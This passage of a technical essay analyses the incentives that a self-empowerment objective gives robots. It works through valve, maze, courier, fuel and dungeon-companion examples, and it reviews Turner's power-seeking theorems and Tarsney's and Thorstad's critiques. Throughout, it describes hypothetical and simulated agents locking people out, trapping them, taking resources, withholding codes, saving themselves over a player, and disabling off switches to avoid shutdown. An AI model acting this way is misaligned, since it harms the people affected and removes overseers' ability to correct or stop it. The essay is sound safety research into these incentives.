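If the person toggles the valve half the time, the robot has 0 bits of empowerment, because no one can tell from the final position what the robot did. At $q = 0.1$ it has about 0.53 bits, and at $q = 0.01$ about 0.92. If the robot locks the person out, $q$ falls to zero and it has the full 1 bit. Locking the person out therefore gains it $h(q)$ bits, so it gains most by locking out the people who use the valve most unpredictably. With ten separate valves, each at $q = 0.1$, locking people out of all of them would gain it about 4.7 bits.

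The person has done nothing hostile here. An off switch can stop the robot from doing anything, while a shared valve can reduce its empowerment by at most one bit, but a building contains far more valves, doors and thermostats than off switches. The person's loss can also be larger than the robot's gain. If the robot never touches the valve, the person has one bit of empowerment over it. At $q = 0.1$, the lock takes that bit from the person and adds only 0.47 bits to the robot's empowerment.

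Salge and Polani's remark holds for full control, where one agent decides the outcome whatever the other does. Partial control is less rivalrous. If the robot and the person each toggle the valve 10% of the time, each has 0.53 bits, for a total slightly above one bit. If neither ever touches it, each has a full bit, because either could set it and expect the setting to last. Each agent's score is lowered by the other's use of the valve, not by the other's ability to use it. A robot that holds options without using them could therefore leave the person's control intact, but the person's ordinary use of the house would still lower the robot's score.

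### Predictable people

The formula gives the same value for $q = 1$ as for $q = 0$. A person who always toggles the valve does not reduce the robot's capacity, because the robot can allow for the toggle. So the robot can recover the lost capacity without excluding anyone if it can predict what the person will do.

The robot could do this harmlessly. Suppose someone opens the valve every morning and leaves it alone for the rest of the day. A robot that ignores the clock treats the toggle as noise, but one that has learned the routine knows when to expect it and has the full bit at every hour, without changing the person's life at all. The robot could also ask people to say in advance when they will need the valve, which is slightly inconvenient for them. Or it could put the valve on a timetable, hide the handle outside certain hours, or reward people for keeping to a routine. If all these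 methods make the person equally predictable, they score equally on the term, and the robot will prefer the easiest.

A designer can also build the prediction into the robot's model. Salge and Polani report that Guckelsberger and colleagues did this for the companion character in their dungeon game. The companion had been avoiding the player because it treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it. When they changed its model to assume that the player would never kill it, it became less inclined to flee. Similarly, the designer could have the robot assume $q = 0$ for the valve. The robot would then have no reason to install a lock, but it would be wrong about the valve, and a robot that corrects its model from experience would discover the error.

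Part of the incentive comes from how researchers usually calculate empowerment, with the robot's whole action sequence fixed in advance. Salge and Polani say their paper does not treat true multi-agent empowerment, because this calculation leaves out the robot's reactions to other agents. In the valve example, a robot that could see the person's choice and act afterwards could put the valve in either position, so it would have the full bit of empowerment however often the person used the valve. Allowing reactions in the calculation would therefore remove the reason to lock the person out, but it would also give the robot a reason to secure the last move, which only one of them can have.

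### Two agents in a maze

The valve is a single device, so we can't infer from it that such conflicts would be common in a larger world. Researchers have studied this question mainly by measuring power, the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, rather than empowerment in bits. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agents with badly specified objectives would compete with people and take resources from them, since "There are only so many resources to go around." This argument is informal, because the theorems he summarises describe which actions tend to be best for a single decision-maker and do not establish when two agents sharing a world will come into conflict.

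In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested the question in simulation. They put two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a 31-cell maze. They drew each agent's rewards at random and independently, so that neither had a built-in interest in helping or harming the other. For each set of rewards, the human agent first learned its best behaviour without a trained AI in the maze. They then froze that behaviour and let the AI learn its best response to it. They defined an agent's power in a given state as the future reward it could expect from there, averaged over all the sets of random rewards.

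They then measured the correlation between the two agents' power across every combination of positions. A correlation of +1 would mean that states that are good for one agent are equally good for the other, and −1 would mean that one agent's advantage is always the other's disadvantage. They did this for short-sighted agents, for which a reward kept 10% of its value with each step of delay, and for far-sighted agents, for which it kept 99%.

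| Agents | Both may occupy the same cell | They may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. The human was generally worse off when the AI had more options nearby. For example, in two states where the short-sighted human stood in the same cell, its power was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction with more ways to go.

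When the agents could not share a cell, the correlation between their power became less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost power when they stood next to each other, because each blocked the other's way, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI could now shut the human in. One corridor in the upper right of the maze was a dead end, and the AI had the most power when the human was inside it and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human had much less power in those states. Harris and simonsdsuo saw signs of this only when agents kept more than about 90% of a reward's value per step, and the effect then appeared fairly abruptly. They call this observation anecdotal and did not publish the data.

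The corridor is the clearest case in these studies of one agent gaining power because the other loses it. The AI was not rewarded for trapping the human or for power itself. Its position was valuable because having the human out of the way helped with many of the goals it might have had. A robot that maximises empowerment could have a similar reason to shut a person in a side room, where they could not step unpredictably into its path.

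Several features of the set-up make conflict more likely than in ordinary life. The human's behaviour was fixed before the AI began to learn, so the human could not learn to avoid the corridor or to bargain. The random rewards belonged to combinations of positions, so whenever the AI moved, it changed what each cell was worth to the human, even when the two could pass through each other. The agents' goals were also completely independent. If the two had always received the same rewards, their power would have been identical in every state by definition, and they would have had no reason to compete for it.

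The results also concern the value of positions more than what the agents did, so they show that the AI had something to gain from trapping the human but not how often it did so. However, the value of positions drives the behaviour of a robot with a self-empowerment term, so a similar pattern in its scores would be enough to give it an incentive to trap someone.

### When the robot's gain costs people nothing

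The self-empowerment term does not by itself cause conflict. If there is more of a resource than anyone can use within their planning horizon, the robot has no reason to take the surplus. A robot that can burn one unit of fuel per step and looks ten steps ahead gets about 3.46 bits of empowerment from ten units and the same from a hundred, so it can leave ninety of the hundred for people. If it looks a hundred steps ahead, it has a use for all hundred. It may also want a reserve if it expects others to draw on the supply unpredictably. Whether a resource is abundant therefore depends partly on the robot, and a successor that looks further ahead can make the same supply scarce.

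Knowledge is usually easier to share than fuel. After the robot reads the label on the lift's levers, a person can still read it, and then both can work the lift. But some knowledge gives control over things that one party can use only at another's expense. If the robot knows the code for a locked valve and a person does not, telling the person raises $q$ above zero and lowers the robot's score. A robot that freely shares a map of the building may therefore still have a reason to withhold the access codes.

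Agents can also avoid interfering with each other by staying far apart. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, once the robot was far enough away, its position made no difference to the person's empowerment because it could no longer affect anything the person did or sensed. Distance protects people less as the horizon grows. Two agents twenty steps apart on an open grid cannot reach any of the same cells if both look five steps ahead, but with a horizon of ten steps both can reach the middle.

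Sometimes an agent gains from having others around. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* cites earlier simulations of groups in which coordinated agents raised their overall empowerment. In one of these, the agents had sensors that measured how many others were nearby, and they gathered in clusters because an agent alone could not vary that reading much. A robot whose sensors cover what people do might likewise have a reason to stay near them, but it might still try to control what they do.

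## Power as an objective compared with power as a means

A robot with a self-empowerment term guards its off switch and gathers resources because both give it more capacity to act, which its designer has rewarded. Much of the literature on AI risk predicts the same behaviour on the grounds that power helps a machine achieve whatever other objectives it has. Critics have disputed several parts of this argument. Some of their objections do not apply to a self-empowerment term, because they question whether other objectives would lead a machine to seek power, and here the designer has rewarded power directly.

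### The argument from arbitrary goals

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its best-known form. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent has final goals, which it wants for their own sake, and it chooses actions that serve them.
2. Staying in operation, holding resources and keeping options open would help with a very wide range of final goals. A robot that no longer works can't fetch coffee or make paperclips.
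3. Agents with many different final goals will therefore seek survival, resources and options.

This is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means. As Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, writers have expanded the list to include information, better reasoning and protection of the agent's own goals, and most of these count as forms of power.

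The conclusion alone doesn't show that such agents are dangerous. The usual argument for danger has three more premises: high intelligence guarantees no particular final goals, designers cannot easily be sure before deployment that they have trained out an unwanted tendency, and a very capable agent seeking power would do people serious harm.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state each action leads to. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

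Their measure of power, like the one in the maze experiment, averages the reward an agent could expect from a state over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

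If every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off collects the reward of only one state, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3. With $n$ states that it can reach in one step and stay in, its power is $n/(n+1)$. Going from 16 such states to 32 raises power only from 0.94 to 0.97, while empowerment rises by one bit. Empowerment has no upper limit, unlike power on this measure, which cannot exceed 1.

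Turner and colleagues point out other differences between their measure of power and empowerment. They construct a small world in which a state's empowerment alternates between values as the horizon switches between odd and even. They also give two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one state lets the agent control an intermediate outcome and a later outcome independently. A theorem about their measure therefore doesn't automatically hold for empowerment.

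Their main results depend on a symmetry between the futures that two actions make available. A future is a record of how much time the agent spends in each state. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns every future in the second set into one in the first. For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off or enter a room and settle at the desk or the window. Swapping the labels "off" and "desk" turns the future in which the robot is off into the one in which it settles at the desk. The room's futures therefore contain a copy of the only future available from switching off, plus the future at the window.

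As an example of what "most reward functions" means, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to "off", "desk" and "window" in six ways. A robot that maximizes only its long-run average reward will switch itself off in the two cases where "off" gets the 3, and will stay on in the other four. With 99 places to settle besides "off", and rewards that all differ, it would switch itself off in only one case in a hundred.

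Turner and colleagues generalise this count by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's numbers among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. A tie meets this definition, but they also prove that the reverse claim fails when the first action offers strictly more options. The definition counts every reassignment equally, though they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to choose some than others.

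"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that most reward functions favour keeping options open, under certain conditions. One version of the result holds for every discount rate but requires an exact symmetry that few environments have. Another covers agents that maximise average reward and applies much more widely. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes available, so most reward functions favour staying alive. The same reasoning applies to shutdown when it is modelled as a state the agent cannot leave.

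The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. In his 2022 thesis, Turner extended them to a wide range of other decision-making procedures. The 2021 paper also includes a conjecture that, for discount rates close to 1, agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### When the designer rewards power itself

Seeking power is not always the best way to reach a goal, even in these models. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving north leads to a state with power 3/4 and moving northeast leads to one with power 2/3. If rewards are random and the agent is far-sighted, northeast is still the best move with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most goals. An agent rewarded for power itself would always go north.

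When the designer writes power into the objective, the argument no longer depends on the second premise or the inference to the conclusion. We can expect the robot to seek power, without knowing its other goals, if it chooses actions that raise its score and if staying on and acquiring resources raise that score.

The motive to keep power can also outlast the task. A courier robot with ten parcels to deliver needs its battery and an open route until the tenth parcel arrives. If its only objective is the deliveries, it then has no further use for either, and someone can switch it off without affecting its goal. A self-empowerment term gives it the same reason to stay on after the tenth delivery as before the first. The difference is smaller for a task with no natural end, such as keeping a building warm. Even without that term, a courier that can never be quite certain the last parcel arrived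 might have a reason to stay on and check.

An agent that values power only as a means will use it up to achieve its goal. A courier robot of this kind will make the tenth delivery even if doing so drains its battery completely. If its objective also includes a self-empowerment term, draining the battery reduces its reward, so it will make the delivery only if the task reward is larger than that loss. The term can also reward the robot for gaining power the task doesn't require. A second set of keys that opens no door on the route doesn't help with the deliveries, but it may add several bits to the robot's empowerment.

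An agent could also come to value power for its own sake without anyone writing that into its objective. In *Intrinsic power seeking*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, suggests that training repeatedly reinforces power-seeking because many tasks involve gaining power, and he sees a decent chance that the system develops such a preference. In reply, the commenter gwern doubted that this differed from ordinary instrumental power-seeking. There is no such doubt about a robot that computes its empowerment and takes the highest-scoring action, because the formula is its objective.

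It is less clear how a robot trained with empowerment as a reward would behave. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites Turner's view that trained policies don't optimise reward, and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all. The robot might learn habits that raised its empowerment during training without pursuing empowerment in new situations.

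### Does ideal intelligence lead to empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that power-seeking can come directly from maximising empowerment as well as from pursuing reward. They also claim that an ideally intelligent agent maximises empowerment anyway.

Hayashi and Takahashi begin with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, updates its beliefs about which one it is in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real machine could do this calculation. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the exhaustive search with learning. It keeps a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, that predicts its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi use a form that penalizes the gap between $\zeta$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*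 \parallel \zeta)$, which is zero when the two match.

Variational empowerment is an estimate that researchers use when the exact value is too hard to compute. It relies on a learned guess about which actions led to a given outcome, and it falls short of the true mutual information by the error in that guess. Hayashi and Takahashi identify this error with the Self-AIXI penalty, summed over the $k$ steps of the horizon:

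$$\text{variational empowerment} = I(\text{actions};\text{outcome}) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \parallel \zeta_i)$$

As the agent learns, the penalty falls to zero and the estimate rises. On this argument, an agent improving its policy is also maximising its empowerment, and so seeks power.

The equation does not support that conclusion, because the derivation shows only that the estimate becomes accurate, not that the agent gains control. Suppose an agent is in a position where the mutual information is 2 bits and the error is 1 bit, so its variational empowerment is 1 bit. Once it has learned, the error is gone and its variational empowerment is 2 bits, but its position has not improved. If a neighboring position is worth 5 bits, removing the error gives the agent no reason to move there.

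The first term on the right is also a problem, because the derivation puts the optimal policy where empowerment requires the distribution over actions that maximises mutual information. In a world without chance, an agent that always takes the single best action never varies its actions, so the mutual information is zero however many options it has. The proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI doesn't help either, because AIXI maximises reward, and any power it seeks could be purely instrumental. Hayashi and Takahashi even suggest reducing the weight of the empowerment term over time so that reward dominates.

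The paper includes no experiments. The part of its argument that still holds is an example from its conclusion, in which an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both give the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. This preference follows from the definition of the objective, without any of the theory about AIXI, and it applies to any robot whose designer has added an empowerment term to its objective.

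### The critics' objections, with power in the objective

Tarsney accepts part of the instrumental argument. He represents an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents are likely to do.

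His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control, which is easiest to see with four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which option an agent will probably take without knowing which kind of agent it is.

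This objection does not apply to a robot that maximises its own empowerment. If its sensors can tell the four outcomes apart, the first option gives it $\log_2 4 - \log_2 3$, or about 0.42 bits, and the second about 0.21 bits. The robot therefore takes the first, regardless of what anyone might have wanted the control for. Because empowerment is a single number, it ranks every pair of positions, and a designer with the right model could predict the robot's choice.

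Tarsney also considers agents that like or dislike power for its own sake. If nothing is known about an agent, he thinks it natural to suppose that the two attitudes are equally likely. But the attitude of a robot with a self-empowerment term is known, because its designer chose to make it value power for its own sake.

Tarsney's point about feasibility is harder to answer. He expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one, where many parties hold each other in check and grabbing power is risky. Those risks can also restrain a robot with a self-empowerment term, just as needing a technician's help could keep it from tampering with its switch. But Tarsney also allows that an agent might forgo power because its prospects are already good without it, and for a robot that values only its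 own empowerment, how good its prospects are depends on how much it can control.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, both in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which shares much of its text. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

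Once the designer rewards power, the robot has a reason to pursue it whether or not power serves its other goals. How far it goes still depends on the rest of its objective, and a large enough penalty for harming people could restrain it as Thorstad's scruples would. It also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. A floor-cleaning robot that looks five steps ahead might block a doorway, but it can't plan to take over a building. A self-empowerment term therefore does not establish Thorstad's third claim.

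Thorstad objects to the counting in Turner and colleagues' theorem on similar grounds. An agent acts on the rewards it has, even though most reassignments of those rewards may favour staying on. In his example, being switched off is worth 3, the states in one room are worth up to 2, and those in another are worth up to 1. This agent switches itself off, whatever it would have done with other rewards. In the 2024 version, Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who try to choose good rewards and may often succeed.

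A self-empowerment term can undo such a choice. In Thorstad's example, the first room has a state worth 2 where the agent can stay or move on, which gives it one bit of one-step empowerment. With a term of weight $w$, remaining there is worth $2 + w$ per step while being off is still worth 3, so the agent stays on once $w$ exceeds 1. With 16 distinguishable outcomes there instead of two, any weight above 0.25 would be enough. The result doesn't depend on counting reward functions, so the objection no longer applies.

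Thorstad also asks whether the danger would be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can enter Dreamland but not leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents should enter. Thorstad argues that if a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as one state, then we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

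The trick might work better on a robot that maximises empowerment, which counts different sensor readings whether or not the differences matter. A Dreamland with 64 distinguishable states provides 6 bits of empowerment, so a robot with 4 bits outside would enter. But the trick would not be a lasting solution. A robot that looks ten steps ahead on the open grid from the earlier examples has about 7.79 bits, so it would stay out until someone built a larger Dreamland. Once inside, it would also have a reason to protect the machine that runs Dreamland, if its model included that machine.

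Thorstad's last group of objections concerns moral understanding. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer quickly, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is evidence of understanding, but an answer in conversation is little evidence of what a system would do. It also bears only indirectly on a planner that scores positions in bits. Such a robot could understand that people want a door left open, but this would not change its choice unless some other part of its objective gave weight to that understanding.

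### A small term beside a task

If a designer adds a small self-empowerment term to a task, the robot's total score is

$$\text{task reward} + w \times \text{empowerment}.$$

When $w$ is small, the robot chooses the option that is best for the task unless another is nearly as good. If its options are equally good for the task, the self term determines its choice, however small $w$ is.

The courier with no more parcels to deliver can wait in the hall, where people can reach its switch and it has 3 bits of empowerment, or behind a locked door, where it has 4. The task reward is the same in both places, so at $w = 0.01$ waiting behind the door scores 0.01 more, and a robot that always takes the highest-scoring option goes there. Reducing $w$ to a millionth of that doesn't change the choice, and only setting it to zero does. At $w = 0.01$, a robot that used soft maximisation, with the odds of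 each action proportional to the exponential of its score, would choose the locked door only about 50.25% of the time.

Salge and Polani intended the empowerment term partly for breaking ties between actions that serve the task equally well. This use could still harm people, even though the task loses nothing. A task reward usually covers only a few features of the world, and it may leave out whether people can reach a switch or get through a door. If it does, the robot may choose between actions that affect people's access based on its own empowerment.

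Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier theorem that covers near-indifference. They modelled an agent that divides the universe into regions and adds up the value of each. In Thorstad's account, the agent doesn't mind stripping resources from a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use them elsewhere. If it cares about the region but could lose at most $c$ there, it will still take the resources when they bring it more than $c$ elsewhere.

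A self-empowerment term rewards the robot for gaining resources even when the task has no use for them. Say the courier's task reward falls by at most 0.05 if it takes over a storeroom that the staff use, and the tools inside would give it 10 more bits of empowerment. If the term's weight is $w = 0.01$, the tools add 0.1 to its total reward, so it takes the room. Without the term, it would have left the room to the staff to avoid the loss.

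The weight is also a poor guide to the size of the effect if the robot collects the reward at every step. At $w = 0.01$, one extra bit of empowerment is worth 0.01 per step. Over an unlimited future, this adds up to 1 with a discount rate of 0.99 and 10 with a discount rate of 0.999. If a one-off task reward of 5 would permanently reduce the robot's empowerment by one bit, the robot would accept it in the first case and refuse it in the second. The designer could test the weight on a short-sighted robot, find it safely small, and then use it in a more far-sighted one.

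Thorstad replies to Benson-Tilsen and Soares that designers can give a high weight to the region where people live. For the courier, this would mean an objective whose value falls by more than 0.1 if the staff lose the storeroom.

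## Adding human empowerment to the same objective

The courier would leave the staff their storeroom if its objective fell far enough when they lost it. Salge and Polani offer a general way to arrange this. The designer gives weights to the robot's empowerment, the person's empowerment and the transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, and adds them up in a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_r\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{robot}} + w_h\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}} + w_t\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}}$$

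The robot takes the action with the highest expected total.

The weights determine how the robot trades the person's empowerment against its own. With $w_h = 0.9$ and $w_r = 0.1$, one bit of the person's empowerment counts as much as nine bits of the robot's. If nothing else changes, the robot will reduce the person's empowerment by one bit to gain ten bits of its own, but not to gain eight. People's safety therefore depends on how much the robot can gain at their expense.

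### What each term discourages

The human-empowerment term discourages the robot from blocking a person's way or making the results of their actions unpredictable. It can also reward active help. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam stopped a person from crossing a room but did not affect the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam with its body, but blocking it made a difference only when the person was close enough to cross.

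The human empowerment term can also stop the robot from locking people out. In the valve example, where the person toggles the valve 10% of the time, the lock raised the robot's empowerment by 0.47 bits and lowered the person's by 1 bit. The lock therefore lowers the combined objective if human empowerment has more than about half the weight of robot empowerment.

However, the term protects people only as far as the robot can recognise them and model what they can do and perceive. Salge and Polani note that the designer's choice of human sensors determines which of a person's abilities the robot will protect. They also think the term is better at preventing immediate obstruction than long-term harm, because its horizon is short.

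A term for one person's empowerment also leaves out everyone else's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes a simulated flock of 100 agents in which every agent except the leader maximised the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction. A robot serving one owner might similarly have a reason to make bystanders give way.

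The transfer term discourages the robot from drifting away from the person or ignoring them. A person can directly change what the robot senses, for example by moving an object, or change it indirectly by doing something the robot sees and responds to. Because the term counts this indirect influence, it rewards the robot for responding to each of the person's actions in the same way every time. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) uses a related reward in training, based on transfer empowerment from the other agents' actions to the learner's own action.

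If the robot and the person could both sense everything, the human and transfer terms would be identical. Salge and Polani keep them separate partly so a designer can weight them differently, and they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer.

### A companion in a dungeon game

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) tested a weighted sum on a computer-controlled companion in a simple dungeon game. The player had to get through rooms and corridors to a goal while enemies attacked. Characters took turns to move one step, shoot or do nothing. Enemies always chased or shot at the nearest character on the other side. The companion sensed its own position, direction and health, and any characters within two cells.

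The researchers wanted the companion to protect the player first, then to support the player without getting in the way, and then to keep itself alive so that it could go on helping. They gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, transfer empowerment 0.3 and the companion's own empowerment 0.2. They found these weights by experiment and used a horizon of two turns. Their transfer term measured how much the companion's actions could affect the player's sensors, the opposite direction to Salge and Polani's term. It therefore rewarded the companion for being able to affect the player.

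In the first scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment was above zero, whatever the weights on the other two terms. At first this worked only when the player was close to death. Wounded characters in the game could act as well as healthy ones, so an injury didn't lower empowerment unless the companion predicted death within its horizon. The researchers therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell, and the companion then protected the player from injury too.

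In the second scene, the player walked down a narrow corridor into another room. The companion would have stayed behind if it had acted only on its own empowerment, but it followed the player when the transfer weight was at least 0.3. The default weight was exactly 0.3, only just high enough to make the companion follow.

The third scene tested whether the companion got in the player's way. It tended to stand diagonally from the player, close but not blocking any of the player's moves. It also avoided the player's line of fire until Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" rule, which made it ignore any player action that would reduce the companion's empowerment to zero with more than a set probability. They consider this kind of coordination strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

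A robot following this rule would also assume that nobody was going to switch it off, because that would reduce its empowerment to zero. It would therefore gain nothing by disabling the switch. This is convenient for the designer, but it relies on a false belief about people, which a robot that learns from experience could lose the first time someone switched it off and on again.

### When the companion saved itself first

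In the last scene, one enemy threatened the companion while another threatened the player. When the player could survive a shot, the companion first escaped its own attacker and let the player be hurt. It then killed the player's attacker in time to save the player, and finally dealt with its own. When the researchers reduced the player's health to one point, so that the next shot would be fatal, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

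Some invented numbers show how the same weights can produce both results. Suppose the companion and the player have 4 bits each, the companion has 2 bits of influence on the player, and an injury would halve the player's empowerment. If the companion saves itself, the total is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2 = 2.4.$$

If the robot dies protecting the player, only the player's term is left, and the total is $0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$, so the robot saves itself when the player would survive the shot. If the shot would kill the player, saving itself leaves only $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, so the robot sacrifices itself.

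If the companion has 12 bits of empowerment instead of 4, letting the player die scores $0.2 \times 12 = 2.4$, which is more than 2.0, so it lets the player die. This happens whenever it has more than 10 bits. The weights are the same as before, and the only change is that the companion can do more.

Salge and Polani defend the companion's choice in the version where the player was only wounded. A player might reasonably accept a small injury to keep the companion, provided the companion is right that the injury will be small. They compare this with a robot that must choose between scratching one person and letting every robot on earth be destroyed. A strict reading of Asimov's laws would require the robot to avoid the scratch, although losing every robot would leave people much worse off.

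This is a good argument for sometimes letting a robot save itself, but it doesn't explain why the companion did so. With a horizon of two turns, the companion could not have considered how much the player would need it later in the game. It saved itself because the sum included its own empowerment and its influence on the player. It would presumably have saved itself even if the player had no further use for it. Salge and Polani ask whether there is any non-arbitrary way to set the trade-off.

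In a follow-up study, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the character into an enemy by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The enemy's behaviour depended heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.5 on its own empowerment and −0.5 on the player's, an enemy that could shoot from a distance stayed in its own area and killed the player only if the player came in. With less weight on its own empowerment and more on reducing the player's, it hunted the player down.

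When the researchers gave this enemy the ability to heal, it pushed the player into lava and then healed them enough to survive but not to escape. The researchers attribute this to the enemy's own empowerment, because it could keep controlling a living player. With a lower weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die. When only one recharging tile was available, the wounded enemy pushed the player off it. The enemy was hostile because its objective put a negative weight on the player's empowerment, so the companion would not necessarily behave this way. But the companion's objective also rewarded its own empowerment and its influence over the player, and only the positive weight on the player's empowerment discouraged it from keeping the player alive and helpless.

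These results are evidence only of what a weighted sum can do in a few hand-built scenes. The companion and enemy experiments were "qualitative, observational vignette studies", according to a thesis abstract listed by the QMUL Game AI Research Group (2020) at Queen Mary University of London. Guckelsberger and colleagues also warn that their exact weights might not work in another game, and suggest ranking the terms strictly instead or tuning the weights through automated play.

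### Dividing fuel and devices by weight

The effect of the robot's capability is easier to see when it and a person share a fixed supply. Suppose the robot divides 98 units of fuel, taking $r$ for itself and leaving $h$ for the person, to maximise

$$w_r\,k\log_2(1+r) + w_h\log_2(1+h), \qquad r + h = 98,$$

with $w_r = 0.1$ and $w_h = 0.9$. The number $k$ is how well the robot turns fuel into options compared with the person. For example, if each unit adds one more setting to each of $k$ independent motors, $r$ units give the robot $(1+r)^k$ combinations, which is $k\log_2(1+r)$ bits.

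The total is highest when moving a little fuel from one to the other would make no difference:

$$\frac{w_r k}{1+r} = \frac{w_h}{1+h}.$$

At $k = 1$, the robot takes 9 units, since $0.1/10 = 0.9/90$. As $k$ rises, it takes more, here in whole units:

| $k$ | Robot's units | Person's units | Person's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 89 | 6.49 bits |
| 10 | 52 | 46 | 5.55 bits |
| 100 | 91 | 7 | 3 bits |
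| 1,000 | 98 | 0 | 0 bits |

The person can use fuel just as well in the last row as in the first, but they lose it because the robot has become better at using it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) mentions a related problem in adding up welfare, the "utility monster", which gets so much out of every resource that maximising total welfare means giving it nearly everything. A robot with a large $k$ is in the same position.

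The logarithm also makes the person's loss look small. Between the first row and the second, the person loses almost half their fuel but less than one bit of empowerment. A designer who monitored only the person's empowerment might consider the change minor. To keep the robot at 9 units when $k$ is 10, the designer would have to cut $w_r$ from 0.1 to 0.01, and cut it again after every improvement.

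Fuel at least has diminishing returns, so the robot leaves the person some of it over a wide range of $k$. Independent devices do not. Suppose the 98 units are separate devices that only one of them can control, and each gives the person one bit or the robot $k$ bits. The total is now

$$0.1\,k\,r + 0.9\,h.$$

Each device is worth $0.1k$ in the robot's hands and 0.9 in the person's, however many either already has. The robot therefore leaves all 98 devices with the person if $k$ is below 9 and takes them all if $k$ is above 9. A robot with $k = 8$ would take no devices during tests, but after a modest upgrade to $k = 10$ it would take all 98.

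### Does transfer empowerment protect the off switch?

The transfer term gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch, because the switch lets a person affect what the robot senses. The person can press it or leave it alone, which makes two outcomes and at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Against this stands the robot's loss of $p\log_2 n$ bits from the earlier switch example, with shutdown probability $p$ and $n$ possible outcomes. If the robot considers only these two terms, it keeps the switch when

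$$w_t > w_r\,p\log_2 n.$$

With equal weights and $p = 0.25$, the robot would lose one bit at $n = 16$, which equals the value of the person's influence. At $n = 256$, it would lose 2 bits while the person's influence is still worth only one, so the robot disables the switch.

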